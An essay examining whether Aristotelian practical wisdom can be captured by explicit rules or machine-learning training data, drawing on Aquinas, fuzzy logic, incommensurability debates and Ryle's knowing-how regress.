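# Whether prudence can be reduced to explicit rules or a training dataset

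## The argument and the terms it uses

Prudence, or practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek, *prudentia* in Latin), is the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation. In this sense the word has little to do with caution or looking after oneself. Aristotle gave the classic account in the *Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC, and Thomas Aquinas brought it into Christian moral thought in the thirteenth century. Some philosophers who follow them have concluded that nobody can write prudence down as a set of programmed rules, and that no collection of training examples can convey it to a machine. Writers often assert these two claims together, but each needs its own argument.

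Aquinas discusses a case that can test both conclusions. In *Whether the natural law is the same in all men?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he starts from the principle that people should act according to reason and infers that anyone holding goods in trust should return them to their owner. He thinks this is right in most cases. But if the owner wants the goods back to fight against the keeper's country, returning them would do harm, and Aquinas concludes that it would be unreasonable.

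The example appears long before Aquinas in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates asks about a friend who leaves weapons with him while sane and demands them back when out of his mind. Socrates says nobody would think it right to return them. Plato uses the case to reject the definition of justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts, since returning what one owes is sometimes wrong. Aquinas keeps the principle that one should return what one owes, but says it holds only for the most part.

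The two versions call for different exceptions, which makes the principle hard to turn into an instruction. Someone who learned from Plato to write "return deposited goods unless the owner is mad" would still arm Aquinas's traitor, who may be sane. Adding a clause about treason would still not cover an owner who is sane, loyal and about to shoot his brother. Even a correct decision to withhold the weapons leaves open what to do instead, since the keeper could stall, warn someone, or give the weapons to a third person for safekeeping.

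Aquinas thought that each condition added to the principle of returning goods, such as a certain guarantee or manner of return, would give it more ways to fail. These conditions concern how to return the goods, but a programmer would more likely add exceptions, which can remove failures as well as introduce them. The example does not show whether the list of exceptions would ever be complete.

### Prudence, science and craft

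Aristotle classed prudence as an intellectual virtue, an excellence of thinking, rather than a virtue of character such as courage. He distinguished it from scientific knowledge (*episteme*) and craft (*techne*).

Scientific knowledge concerns what cannot be otherwise. Its conclusions follow from first principles by proof, and someone who has the proof can teach it. Aquinas gives the example that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles, which is true for everyone, including people who have never heard of it. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, describes scientific knowledge in Aquinas as a habit of reaching truth by reasoning from sound premises, and he allows that one could argue an AI system does something similar. Action, by contrast, concerns contingent things, which may turn out one way or another, and here Aquinas finds necessity only in the most general principles.

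Craft also deals with changeable things, but it aims at a product. In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) distinguish production (*poiesis*), which brings about a separate object such as a chair, from action (*praxis*), which begins and ends in the agent. One can therefore judge a chair without asking about the carpenter's motives, but judging a gift requires asking why the giver gave it. Sison and Redín add that judging excellence in production is "entirely rule-based". This seems too strong, because even if an inspector can check a finished chair against a written standard, the carpenter may not have worked from one.

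Prudence needs both general knowledge and a grasp of particulars. Aristotle thought that young people could be good at geometry but not prudent. In a passage quoted in *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018), he explains that practical wisdom is also concerned with particulars, which "become familiar from experience". The keeper of the weapons has to know that one returns deposits, but he also has to notice that this owner, today, is planning something wrong, without anyone telling him in advance that there is anything to notice.

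The traditional claim is that prudence uses rules but that rules are not enough. Aquinas holds that the most general principles are the same for everyone. Sison and Redín hold that a few prohibitions admit no exceptions, and they leave it to prudence to assess the agent's intention and the circumstances.

### Rules, programs and training data

Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, the kind a person can state in a sentence. The keeper may know that the sword belongs to Marcus and that Marcus has joined the enemy. Each fact is also a consideration, a feature of the situation that counts for or against an action. Marcus's ownership counts for returning the sword, and his new allegiance counts against it.

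An explicit rule is a written instruction that fixes what to do whenever stated conditions hold, for instance "if the owner asks for the goods, return them". A computer program is a sequence of instructions that a machine can execute, and a programmer can write explicit rules of conduct into one. Philosophers call morality codifiable if someone could state it in a finite set of principles that give the right verdict in each case without further moral judgement. Groff and Symons (2024), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, remark that there is a very short rule for acting wisely, which is to do what the wise person would do. This rule does not make morality codifiable, because nobody can apply it without already being able to tell what a wise person would do.

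A training dataset consists of examples. Suppose a court has kept records of ten thousand disputes over deposits. Each record describes the case (what the goods were, who asked for them and for what purpose) and gives a respected judge's decision. An engineer encodes the description as a list of numbers *x* and the decision as a number *y*, say 1 for "return" and 0 for "withhold". The machine-learning system is a formula *f*(*x*, *w*), where *w* is a large set of adjustable numbers. Training begins with more or less arbitrary values of *w*. The procedure computes an answer for a recorded case, compares it with the judge's decision, and adjusts *w* slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the formula reproduces most of the decisions. The engineer then tries it on disputes that were not in the records. If its answers are right there too, the system generalises.

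Nobody has to write a rule about treason. If the system withholds swords from traitors, it does so because the judge did, or did something similar in similar cases. Groff and Symons give the real example of Sparrow, a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind. Its designers wanted it to avoid conspiracy theories, so they trained it on many examples of what people commonly take to be conspiracy theories, without defining the term. They also based the training on a list of 19 rules, which shows that rules and examples can go into the same system.

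### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Prudence deals with considerations that are inexact and vary from case to case.
2. Nobody can quantify these considerations.
3. People acquire skill in handling them only through practice in real life.
4. What practice gives people is not a body of propositions.
5. Therefore no set of explicit rules captures prudence.
6. Therefore no training dataset captures prudence.

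Steps 1 to 4 are about people and the matters they have to decide. Steps 5 and 6 are about things that people make, which the first four steps don't mention, so each conclusion needs a further premise.

The obvious way to support step 5 is to claim that a set of rules captures a skill only if it contains what the skilled person knows. This is not true of programs in general. The chess programs that first beat the best human players did so largely by examining millions of positions, which no human player does. Sison and Redín argue that moral reasoning is unlike chess, because chess has a fixed goal external to the player and covers one small domain. These differences may well make prudence harder to program, but they do not show that a program would have to contain what the prudent person knows. A defender of step 5 could argue instead that no finite set of principles captures right action,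 regardless of how prudent people think. Steps 3 and 4 do not support this claim, because they concern human learning and the claim is about morality.

Step 6 needs a different argument, because a dataset is not a list of rules. The judge's ten thousand decisions contain no instructions. One might reply that whatever a system extracts from them amounts to explicit rules, so step 6 follows from step 5. Sison and Redín reason roughly this way. They write that machines lack practical wisdom because "they cannot operate outside given rules", and they apply this to adaptive machines too, arguing that even these never depart from their algorithm (the procedure the machine executes).

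"Rules" in step 5 could mean two things. If it means rules of conduct that a person could read and apply, step 5 has no bearing on trained systems. A trained system does execute rules, but they are rules for adding and multiplying numbers, and none of them are about swords or treason. If step 5 covers those rules too, step 6 does follow, but step 5 then claims that no computation could produce prudence, and steps 1 to 4 are far from establishing that.

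A better premise for step 6 would be that a record of practice lacks something that practice has. Perhaps learners need to live with the consequences of their decisions, or need other people to correct them. Perhaps nobody recorded the cases that matter most. This premise fits well with step 3, but step 3 also partly supports the other side, because if people become prudent by meeting many cases and not by studying principles, a method that learns from cases looks more promising than one that starts from principles.

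### What "capture" can mean

Both conclusions also depend on the word "capture", which people use in three senses. The first is stating the prudent person's reasoning, which would mean writing out why the keeper withheld the sword in enough detail that a reader with no judgement of his own could handle the next case. The second is matching the prudent person's verdicts by any means, so that a system answers "return" or "withhold" wherever the prudent person would. The third is possessing prudence, which for an Aristotelian involves wanting the right things and acting for the right reasons.

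A keeper with excellent judgement may be unable to explain it, so a person can have prudence without being able to state it. Similarly, if the system in the court example generalised well, it would match the judge's verdicts even if nobody could state the judge's reasoning. But a swindler who returns every small deposit in order to win a large one will also match the verdicts of honest people for years.

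Step 4 bears most directly on whether prudence can be stated, because if what the keeper has learned is not a set of propositions, no text will state it in full. Whether anything can match his verdicts is a separate question, and it matters whose verdicts are in the records. Aquinas distinguishes cases where a principle does not hold from cases where it holds but passion or bad habit keeps a person from seeing that it does. His example of the second is Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with theft. A system trained on such people's verdicts would learn to match the judgment of people who were not prudent.

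Berberich and Diepold, who work in electrical and computer engineering in Munich, accept steps 3 and 5. They hold that nobody can program practical wisdom in advance and conclude that a machine has to learn it from experience. They decline to discuss whether such a machine would have real morality or only simulate it. They are content to call it moral if people dealing with it cannot tell its conduct from a human's. This is a rather undemanding version of matching, since the human need not be prudent. They probably do not accept step 2, since Aristotle describes the good deliberator as aiming at what is best "in accordance with calculation", and they infer that a machine could compute the process. The phrase proves little by itself, because the Greek word, *logismos*, can mean reasoning in general as well as numerical calculation.

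Groff and Symons accept both step 5 and step 6. They hold that nobody could code if-then instructions for every situation, and that no fixed training set would yield the right responses either. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could learn from praiseworthy decisions to respond well in routine cases, including new ones, at what they call the level of a nice teenager. They think it would still lack full virtue, which combines good character with prudence, and they expect this to show in its verdicts when values such as honesty and kindness conflict. Although their title is about possession, much of their case is therefore about matching. If a system consistently ranked honesty and kindness as a wise adult would, that part of their case would fail, but they could still deny that the system was wise.

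Sison and Redín give a different argument that a machine cannot possess prudence. They hold that a moral agent performs voluntary actions, which originate in the agent's own will and in knowledge of what he is doing. A machine, on their view, has no will and takes its goals from its designers, so it can select means but never the end. This argument hardly depends on the inexactness of practical matters, so it would stand even if someone quantified every consideration in the deposit case, and it gives no grounds for predicting that a machine's advice about the sword would be bad.

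Other writers deny that AI systems can possess virtue but allow that they can match virtuous behavior to some degree. Tabaczek reports that Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) think AI systems cannot be virtuous but can behave in a virtuous way, and that Schuurman (2023) uses the term "virtue-by-proxy". Tabaczek's own position is similar. He thinks an AI system might satisfy a thin definition of virtue, as a stable and reliable disposition that perfects some power of its bearer, but considers it highly unlikely that anyone will design one with properly human virtues.

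## Inexact considerations and attempts to measure them

Step 1 of the argument, the claim that prudence deals with inexact and varying considerations, goes back to a few short passages in Aristotle. In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he warns his audience not to expect the same precision in every subject. He thinks it is as foolish to demand proofs from an orator as to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician. Noble and just actions vary so much, and cause so much disagreement, that they can seem to exist only by convention. Good things are unreliable too, since wealth has destroyed some people and courage others. A writer on conduct must therefore accept premises and conclusions that hold only for the most part.

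In Book 2, Aristotle goes further. He says that matters of conduct are no more fixed than matters of health, and that particular cases "do not fall under any skill or set of rules". The person acting has to consider what suits the occasion, as a doctor or a ship's navigator does. This is the closest these passages come to step 5, the claim that no set of explicit rules captures prudence. But the comparison doesn't obviously help that claim, because medicine and navigation have plenty of general knowledge that people can write down, and both have adopted a great deal of measurement since Aristotle's day while still needing judgement. In *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*, Aquinas treats them as borderline. He says that crafts have fixed means to their ends and that prudence deals with matters that don't, but he allows that medicine and navigation also need deliberation because their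 means are uncertain.

Aristotle's discussion of equity, in Book 5, explains how general rules go wrong. All law is universal, but universal statements about some things cannot be correct. The legislator writes for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be mistaken. In an unusual case, one should correct the law by asking what the legislator would have said if he had been there. Aristotle attributes the error to the nature of practical affairs, not to the law or the legislator. He compares a decree, a ruling fitted to particular facts, to the lead rule that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. Since a lead rule is still a measuring instrument, the image suits the view that measurement has to adapt to the case better than the view that measurement is impossible.

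In *Whether prudence takes cognizance of singulars?*, an article of the *Summa*, Aquinas agrees with the objection that reason cannot grasp an infinity of particular things, and says that this is why our deliberations are uncertain. But he replies that experience reduces the infinity to a finite number of things that usually happen, and that knowing these is enough for human prudence. If finite experience is enough for people, the endless variety of cases does not by itself establish step 6, the claim about training data, because it does not show that a finite set of examples is too small for a machine. The examples might still be inadequate for some other reason.

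"Inexact" can mean at least four different things. Suppose a woman asks a friend what he thinks of her novel before she sends it to a publisher, and he thinks it has serious faults. "Tell people the truth when they ask for it" is good advice, but it has exceptions. "Harsh" is a vague word, so there may be no definite answer to whether a given reply would be harsh. The friend doesn't know whether criticism would lead her to revise the book or to give up writing. Even if he knew, he might be unable to say how much honesty is worth how much kindness. Logicians and mathematicians have developed a different tool for each difficulty.

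### Generalisations with exceptions

A default rule expresses a generalisation that holds for the most part. Whoever applies it draws a conclusion from a condition unless something they know blocks it. The friend's rule might be to give a frank opinion when asked for one, unless something the friend knows makes the case an exception.

In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. A default rule differs from an ordinary if-then rule because new information can overturn its conclusion. The friend decides to be frank, learns that the novelist's father died this morning, and changes his mind. He doesn't have to rewrite the rule, because it already allowed for exceptions. Default rules therefore fit Aristotle's "for the most part" rather well, and show how a generalisation can guide action without being true in every case.

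It is hard to specify what blocks the conclusion. A programmer can list the exceptions, but the list may be incomplete, as with the goods held in trust. Or the programmer can write "unless frankness would do more harm than good", which leaves that judgment to whoever applies the rule. Default rules can also conflict. "Be honest with people who ask" and "do not hurt a friend needlessly" both apply to the novelist but lead to different conclusions. A common remedy is to give the more specific rule priority, so that a rule about the recently bereaved overrides one about people in general. But neither of the novelist's rules is more specific, so the logic allows two sets of conclusions, each internally consistent, and somebody has to rank the rules.

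Hibbs, in *The Revival of Prudence*, makes a similar point on Aquinas's behalf. He argues that without some basic capacity to see which rules are relevant, a person would need rules for choosing rules, then further rules for choosing those, and so on without end. This seems right about a person who has to interpret every rule before following it. A program avoids the regress because at some level the machine just executes an instruction, but it may still apply a rule that a sensible person would have seen was irrelevant.

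These exceptions have little to do with quantity. "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" also has exceptions, since water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but a physicist can calculate how much lower. Exceptions are a problem for rules, so they are evidence for step 5, but they don't support step 2, the claim that nobody can quantify the considerations.

### Vague terms

Fuzzy sets can represent the meanings of words that have no sharp boundary. An object either belongs to an ordinary set or does not, but it can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1. Suppose, artificially, that the harshness of the friend's reply depends only on how many faults he lists. A reply listing *n* faults could then be harsh to degree 0 if *n* is 3 or less, to degree 1 if *n* is 9 or more, and to degree (*n* − 3)/6 in between. A reply listing five faults would be harsh to degree 0.33, and one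 listing six to degree 0.5.

The usual way to combine these degrees is to take the smaller degree for "and", the larger for "or", and 1 minus the degree for "not". If a reply is harsh to degree 0.5 and public to degree 0.8, it is "harsh and public" to degree 0.5. A program with the rule "if the reply is harsh and public, soften it" can then soften the reply a little or a lot, instead of switching from no softening to full softening at the sixth fault.

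A degree of membership differs from a probability, because it may be unclear whether "harsh" applies even when the friend knows exactly what he is going to say and who will hear it.

The obvious complaint is that the numbers are too exact. The meaning of "harsh" doesn't set the lower limit at three faults rather than four, and two competent speakers would draw different curves. The rules for combining degrees also have odd results. A reply that is harsh to degree 0.5 is "harsh and not harsh" to degree 0.5, although many people would call that description false. Taking the smaller degree discards information, since a half-harsh reply gets the same result whether it is half public or fully public. These defects make the numbers partly arbitrary, but the numbers can still be assigned, and the arbitrariness does little harm where a slightly different curve would lead to nearly the same decision.

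Hibbs warns against taking Aristotle's mean between too much and too little as primarily quantitative, although this description of virtue may seem to suit curves of this kind. For Aquinas, an action observes the mean if the person does it at the right time and place, for the right end, and so on. A reply that lists five faults may be moderately critical and still be wrong because the friend gave it at the novelist's birthday party. Someone could add a scale for how suitable the occasion is, but would first have to notice that the occasion matters.

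### Uncertain facts

In the same question of the *Summa*, Aquinas quotes Isidore of Seville's description of the prudent man as someone who foresees how uncertain things will turn out. The mathematics of this kind of inexactness is well developed.

Suppose the friend expects that if he is frank, the novelist will either revise the book, which he values at +10, or give up writing, which he values at −20. He values saying nothing at 0. If *p* is the probability that she revises, the expected value of frankness is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which equals 30*p* − 20. This is positive when *p* is above two thirds, so he should speak if *p* is 0.8 (an expected value of +4) and keep quiet if it is 0.5 (−5).

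He may have no good reason to pick one value of *p*. Someone who has watched her take criticism for twenty years and someone who met her last week might both guess 0.65, and no one could tell from that number which of them knew her better. The second person could more honestly give a range, such as 0.5 to 0.8, which would put the expected value of frankness between −5 and +4.

A range like this no longer determines what to do. A cautious rule compares the worst expected values and favours silence, since 0 is better than −5, while a bolder rule compares the best ones and favours frankness, since +4 is better than 0. Deciding how cautious to be with a friend's livelihood seems to require prudence, so judgement is still needed to choose the rule. Probabilities also cover only the outcomes that someone thought to list, and the novelist might do something her friend didn't expect, such as publishing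 the book at her own expense.

Insurers and weather forecasters quantify uncertainty every day, so uncertainty is a poor reason for saying that nobody can quantify practical considerations. The weakest numbers in the calculation are +10 and −20, which represent how good it is to improve a book and how bad it is to lose a vocation. These are value judgments, and no amount of evidence about the novelist's temperament would supply them.

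### Incommensurable values

Here, values are incommensurable if nobody can measure them on one common scale. Chang (2013) remarks in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used the word for a jumble of loosely related ideas.

A common scale can fail in a weaker and a stronger way. In the weaker failure, options can be ranked, but the differences between them can't be measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of breakfast, where oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal even if it is impossible to say how much better. A ranking is enough to choose the best option when the outcomes are known, but when they are uncertain, calculating an expected value requires the size of each gain and loss. In the stronger failure, the options can't even be ranked, because neither is better than the other and they are not equally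 good.

The main reason for believing in the stronger failure is what the philosopher Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz gave a well-known example, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career, with a little more pay perhaps, would have to be better than the musical one. But it does not seem to be. The argument has three premises, all of them about the same respect of comparison:

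1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. Improved A is better than A.
3. Improved A is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. Improved A is better than A (premise 2), so it would also be better than B, which contradicts premise 3. A and B are therefore not equally good. Neither is better than the other (premise 1), so none of the three usual relations holds between them.

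This rules out a single score. If A and B each had a score that gave its place in the ranking, one score would be higher or the two would be equal, so A would have to rank above B, below B, or level with it. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* likewise concludes that such a pair has no measure, not even one that records only order.

Mathematicians represent this situation with a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. One way to construct one is to score each option on each value and allow a range of weights. Let A be a frank reply to the novelist, with 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness. Let B be a gentle reply that mentions the main fault only in passing, with 4 and 7. The improved A is as kind as A but a little more candid about the ending, so it scores 8.5 and 3. With a weight *w* on honesty and 1 − *w* on kindness, each reply's total is *w* × honesty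 + (1 − *w*) × kindness. Suppose any *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable.

| Weight on honesty | A (8, 3) | B (4, 7) | Improved A (8.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

If one reply counts as better than another only when its total is higher at every weight in the range, the improved A is better than A. B is neither better nor worse than either version of A, because it scores higher than both at a weight of 0.4 and lower than both at 0.6. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A programmer who settled on the single weight 0.5 would instead find that A and B tie at 5.5 and that the slightest improvement to A breaks the tie.

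So a few lines of code could represent options that no single score ranks. But the program needs the scores and the range of weights as inputs, and the result can depend heavily on the range. The improved A overtakes B at a weight of about 0.47. If the lower limit were 0.48 instead of 0.4, the improved A would beat B at every weight, while the original A and B would remain unranked. Whether a small improvement settles the friend's choice therefore depends on where someone sets the lower limit, and it is hard to see what would justify setting it at 0.4.

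It also matters which quality improves. With the original range, the frank reply's honesty would have to rise from 8 to 10 for the reply to equal B at a weight of 0.4. Raising its kindness from 3 to 4.4 would make it better than B at every weight in that range. A prudent friend might see this without arithmetic and look for a gentler way to say the same things. A program that only compares the replies it is given would never find that third reply, although one that also generated replies might.

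### Whether the values are really incommensurable

One of the two main objections to the small-improvement argument is that the friend merely doesn't know the right weights. Perhaps the right weight on honesty is 0.52. Then the frank reply (A) scores 5.6 and the gentle one 5.44, so A is better and premise 1 is false, though nobody is in a position to know it. On this view, a common scale exists, but people are bad at placing options on it.

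The other reply is that the comparison is vague. *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome, 1997) is the most influential defence of this view. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, some pairs of options may be borderline cases of "better than". It would then be neither true nor false that A is better than B, whereas incommensurability requires it to be false. *The small improvement argument* (Espinoza, 2008) makes the related point that the argument does not show whether a case involves vagueness or incommensurability. Someone to whom neither career seems better may have noticed that it is false that either is better, or only that it is not clearly true.

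Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle. Roughly, if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. If "better" is vague and A improves step by step from being incommensurable with B to being clearly better, there should be a borderline stretch where it is false that B is better and neither true nor false that A is. But the principle implies that A is better throughout that stretch, so the stretch cannot exist. Broome concludes that, since vagueness is undeniable, there is no incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several published counterexamples to the principle, along with attempts to defend versions of it, and advises caution about the conclusion. The vagueness reply does not depend on this argument. Others prefer it because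 everyone already accepts that some words are vague, so it adds no new way for two things to be related.

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, concedes that the small-improvement argument by itself is consistent with vagueness. Her case against the vagueness reply starts from the fact that people can settle a borderline case by stipulation. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, one can stipulate that he is, and no further question remains. But stipulating that investment banking is a better career than interior design, when this is unclear, leaves open how the two careers compare. She calls this open question "resolutional remainder".

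Chang tries to rule out the possibility that the two cases differ only in their stakes, and that stipulating would feel just as hollow if a man's life depended on whether he was bald. She does this by considering only how the items themselves compare, leaving aside outside factors such as a large reward for one answer. Even so, the contrast mainly persuades people who already share her sense that the question about the careers stays open. A defender of vagueness can reply that "better career" is much more complicated than "bald", so no single stipulation makes it fully precise.

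Her second argument concerns sequences of choices. Suppose the friend starts with the improved A, switches to B because neither is better, and then switches to the original A for the same reason. Each step looks permissible, but he ends with a worse reply than the one he started with. Chang holds that such a sequence would be impermissible if the options were vaguely comparable, but is permissible in hard cases, because part of the point of hard cases is to let people change direction even at some loss. That freedom may be plausible for someone who gives up banking for design and later returns to a worse job in a bank. It is less attractive in a machine that gives advice. A programmer who let the machine choose freely among unranked options would probably want it to record the ones it had already rejected.

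Chang herself thinks that options in a hard case are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She asks the reader to compare Michelangelo with Mozart for creativity. She then imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last, and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She thinks that a small difference of one kind between neighbours in the series cannot turn comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Elson objects that the series relies on vagueness, and it does resemble the puzzle in which removing one hair at a time never seems to make a man bald.

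The table of replies to the novelist fits all of these views. If there is one correct weight and nobody knows it, the range from 0.4 to 0.6 reflects the friend's ignorance of it. If "better" is vague, the range contains the acceptable ways of making it precise. Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed that one thing is better than another when everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and that two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either. On his account, the range could contain the weights that a reasonable person may adopt. A program would do the same calculation in each case, so its success or failure could not show which view is correct.

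The philosophical dispute affects step 2. If the friend is merely ignorant, the considerations have quantities, and the claim that nobody can quantify them is only about the limits of human knowledge. If the comparison is vague, a programmer who picks 0.5 is adopting a convention rather than making a mistake. A single score misrepresents the values themselves only if Chang or Raz is right.

### A fuzzy model of wise decisions

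In *Modeling Wise Decision Making*, Kaman, Sharma and Banerjee (2025) used fuzzy sets to measure something close to prudence, and compared their framework with Aristotle's phronesis. They recruited 100 people in India aged 10 to 39, most of them students. Each person looked at 13 drawings of stick figures in difficult situations, such as finding a wallet, seeing a child drown or noticing a tap left running. Participants said aloud what they would do in the place of a marked figure, then rated the wisdom of their decision from 1 to 10.

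The researchers counted words and phrases they took as signs of five components of wisdom. "If I were in that situation" counted towards perspective-taking, "I think" towards reflectiveness, "call the police" towards prosocial orientation (concern to help), "I feel bad" towards what they call reflective empathetic action, and "I might be wrong" towards intellectual humility. They divided each count by the number of words in the reply and converted the result into degrees of membership in the sets Low, Moderate and High. They then used 21 rules to combine the components into a wisdom score between 0 and 1. One rule assigns high wisdom to a person who is high in humility, perspective-taking and reflectiveness. Finally, they paired this score with the person's self-rating, which they interpreted as confidence. A fuzzy value paired with a degree of confidence in it is called a Z-number.

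To check the wisdom score, Kaman and colleagues compared it with established questionnaires. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, it correlated at 0.22 with both the San Diego Wisdom Scale and a measure of perspective-taking, and at 0.20 with the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale. They estimate that the score shares 4 or 5 per cent of its variance with each of these measures. Its correlation with empathic concern, 0.12, was not statistically significant.

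The paper describes the score's relations with supposedly unrelated traits as negligible, but it reports a correlation of −0.31 with extraversion, which is stronger than the score's correlation with any of the wisdom measures. This may be because extraverts talk more. The method divides by the length of the reply, so talking more without using more marker phrases lowers the score.

Even the modest positive results are shaky. Kaman and colleagues say they corrected for the number of comparisons, but the p-values they report for the three positive correlations (0.026, 0.043 and 0.028) are about what correlations of that size would give without correction in a sample of 100. A standard correction across all eleven comparisons would leave only the correlation with extraversion significant.

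The system classed 90 participants as low in wisdom, 10 as moderate and none as high. Kaman and colleagues attribute this to strict criteria and a young sample, but the thresholds may be a simpler explanation. Taken at face value, the published formula rates a reply as high in perspective-taking only if more than 66 per cent of its words are perspective-taking markers, a proportion hardly anyone reaches when talking.

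A stronger correlation with the questionnaires would not have shown that the system measures prudence, because the two wisdom scales rely on people's descriptions of themselves, a weakness that Kaman and colleagues point out. They also did not have independent judges assess whether the participants' decisions were good. Someone who said "I might be wrong, but if I were in that situation I think I would keep the wallet" would collect markers for three components, while someone who said "Give it back" might collect none. The list for prosocial orientation includes phrases such as "try to return it", so what a person decides affects the score somewhat, but how they talk about it affects the score much more.

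Kaman and colleagues quantified features of people's speech rather than the considerations in step 2, such as how much the owner's loss matters compared with the finder's need. A much better version of their system might identify wise speakers accurately and still not help anyone decide what to do with a found wallet.

### How much of step 2 survives

Of the four kinds of inexactness, only incommensurability gives step 2 much support, and it supports a narrower claim than the one the argument makes. If the small-improvement argument succeeds, no single score ranks every pair of options. People might still be able to assign numbers to honesty or kindness separately, and a program might still be able to work with several scores at once. The narrower claim also holds only if the explanations from vagueness and ignorance fail, which is still disputed.

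A better defense of the argument is that the numbers themselves come from judgment. According to one set of notes on Aquinas's *Treatise on Prudence*, the prudent person differs from others in judging which general and particular premises are the right ones to act on in a given situation. Somebody had to make such judgments before the calculation about the novelist could begin. They had to decide that honesty and kindness were the values at stake, decide whether her recent bereavement was relevant, and give the frank reply a 3 for kindness. A friend with poor judgment could follow the same procedure with bad scores and get a precise but worthless answer.

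This shows that measuring the considerations takes judgement, but not that the person using the program has to supply it afresh each time. Examiners use judgement to give essays numerical marks, and other people can still use those marks. An engineer could likewise collect sensible people's scores for many past cases and train a system to estimate scores for new ones. Whether that would work depends on what sensible people know when they give a reply a 3, and on whether they could have learned it other than by practice.

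## Whether practical skill consists in knowing propositions

Suppose a woman has two friends to dinner, sees that they are about to quarrel over a loan, and changes the subject just in time. If asked how she knew when to do it, she may say only that she could tell. According to step 4 of the argument, the skill she gained from practice is not a body of propositions. Philosophers have argued about this kind of claim since the 1940s, mostly with examples such as swimming and chess.

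The modern dispute starts with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* (1949) distinguishes knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. Ryle counts prudence as knowing how. In his view, calling people prudent credits them with an ability to do certain sorts of things, not with knowledge of this or that truth.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle rejects the belief that people act intelligently only if they first consider a proposition about what to do and then carry it out. On this view, he writes, a person "must preach to himself before he can practise". One of his objections is that people do many things well before anyone has formulated the rules. A wit can't give a recipe for good jokes, and people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning. Ryle's regress argument is meant to rule out the possibility that the wit follows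 a recipe without noticing. If acting intelligently always required considering a proposition first, then considering that proposition intelligently would require considering another, and so on without end.

A person can consider a proposition well or badly. The host knows thousands of maxims, and at the table she has to think of "keep friends off the subject of money" rather than a tip about roasting lamb. If her choice of maxim is intelligent only because she first considered another proposition, about which maxims suit dinner parties, she must have chosen that proposition intelligently too, and so on without end, so she would never get to speak. Applying the maxim raises the same difficulty, because it is general and doesn't mention these two friends. Ryle remarks that a soldier does not become a shrewd general merely by accepting Clausewitz's strategic principles.

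The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of the regress with three premises:

1. Whoever does something uses knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To use knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate the proposition.

Contemplating is also something people do, so premise 1 applies to it and the sequence begins again. Ryle concludes that premise 2 is false. But his argument depends on premise 3, which is doubtful. The philosopher Carl Ginet observed that a person leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, usually without formulating any proposition. Anyone who accepts this can reject premise 3 and keep premise 2.

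Premise 1 also needs to be restricted to intentional actions, because a clown who trips on purpose uses knowledge of how to trip, but a clumsy man who trips by accident doesn't. With that restriction, the regress stops wherever someone contemplates a proposition without intending to, as a driver may when braking at a red light. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, suggests that the driver's contemplation could be intentional but unconscious. That is possible, but the regress continues only if the contemplation is intentional every time.

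Brian Weatherson's 2017 version requires only that a performance be intelligent, whether or not it is intentional. Remembering to check the blind spot when reversing is intelligent in this sense, and so is thinking of the right maxim. Defenders of premise 2 can reply that a performance may be evidence of know-how even if know-how did not guide it. This reply is not very satisfying in the dinner example, because people admire the host for being guided by her grasp of the situation. A better reply is that some knowledge guides action directly, without the person having to select it. Ryle has to say the same about know-how, or he would face a regress of his own.

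The regress argument therefore refutes the view that a person consults a rule before every sensible act, but not the claim that her skill consists of knowing truths. It is even weaker against programs, which avoid this regress for the same reason they avoid the regress of rules that Hibbs describes.

### Grasping a proposition in a practical way

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended premise 2 in *Knowing How* (2001). On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if, for some way *w*, she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she grasps this under a "practical mode of presentation". They argue partly from grammar. "Hannah knows how to ride" resembles "Hannah knows where to find a newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper is knowing the answer to a question. Critics reply that other languages work differently. Italians say, literally, that Maria "knows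 to swim", and Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowledge that never introduces a question or a that-clause.

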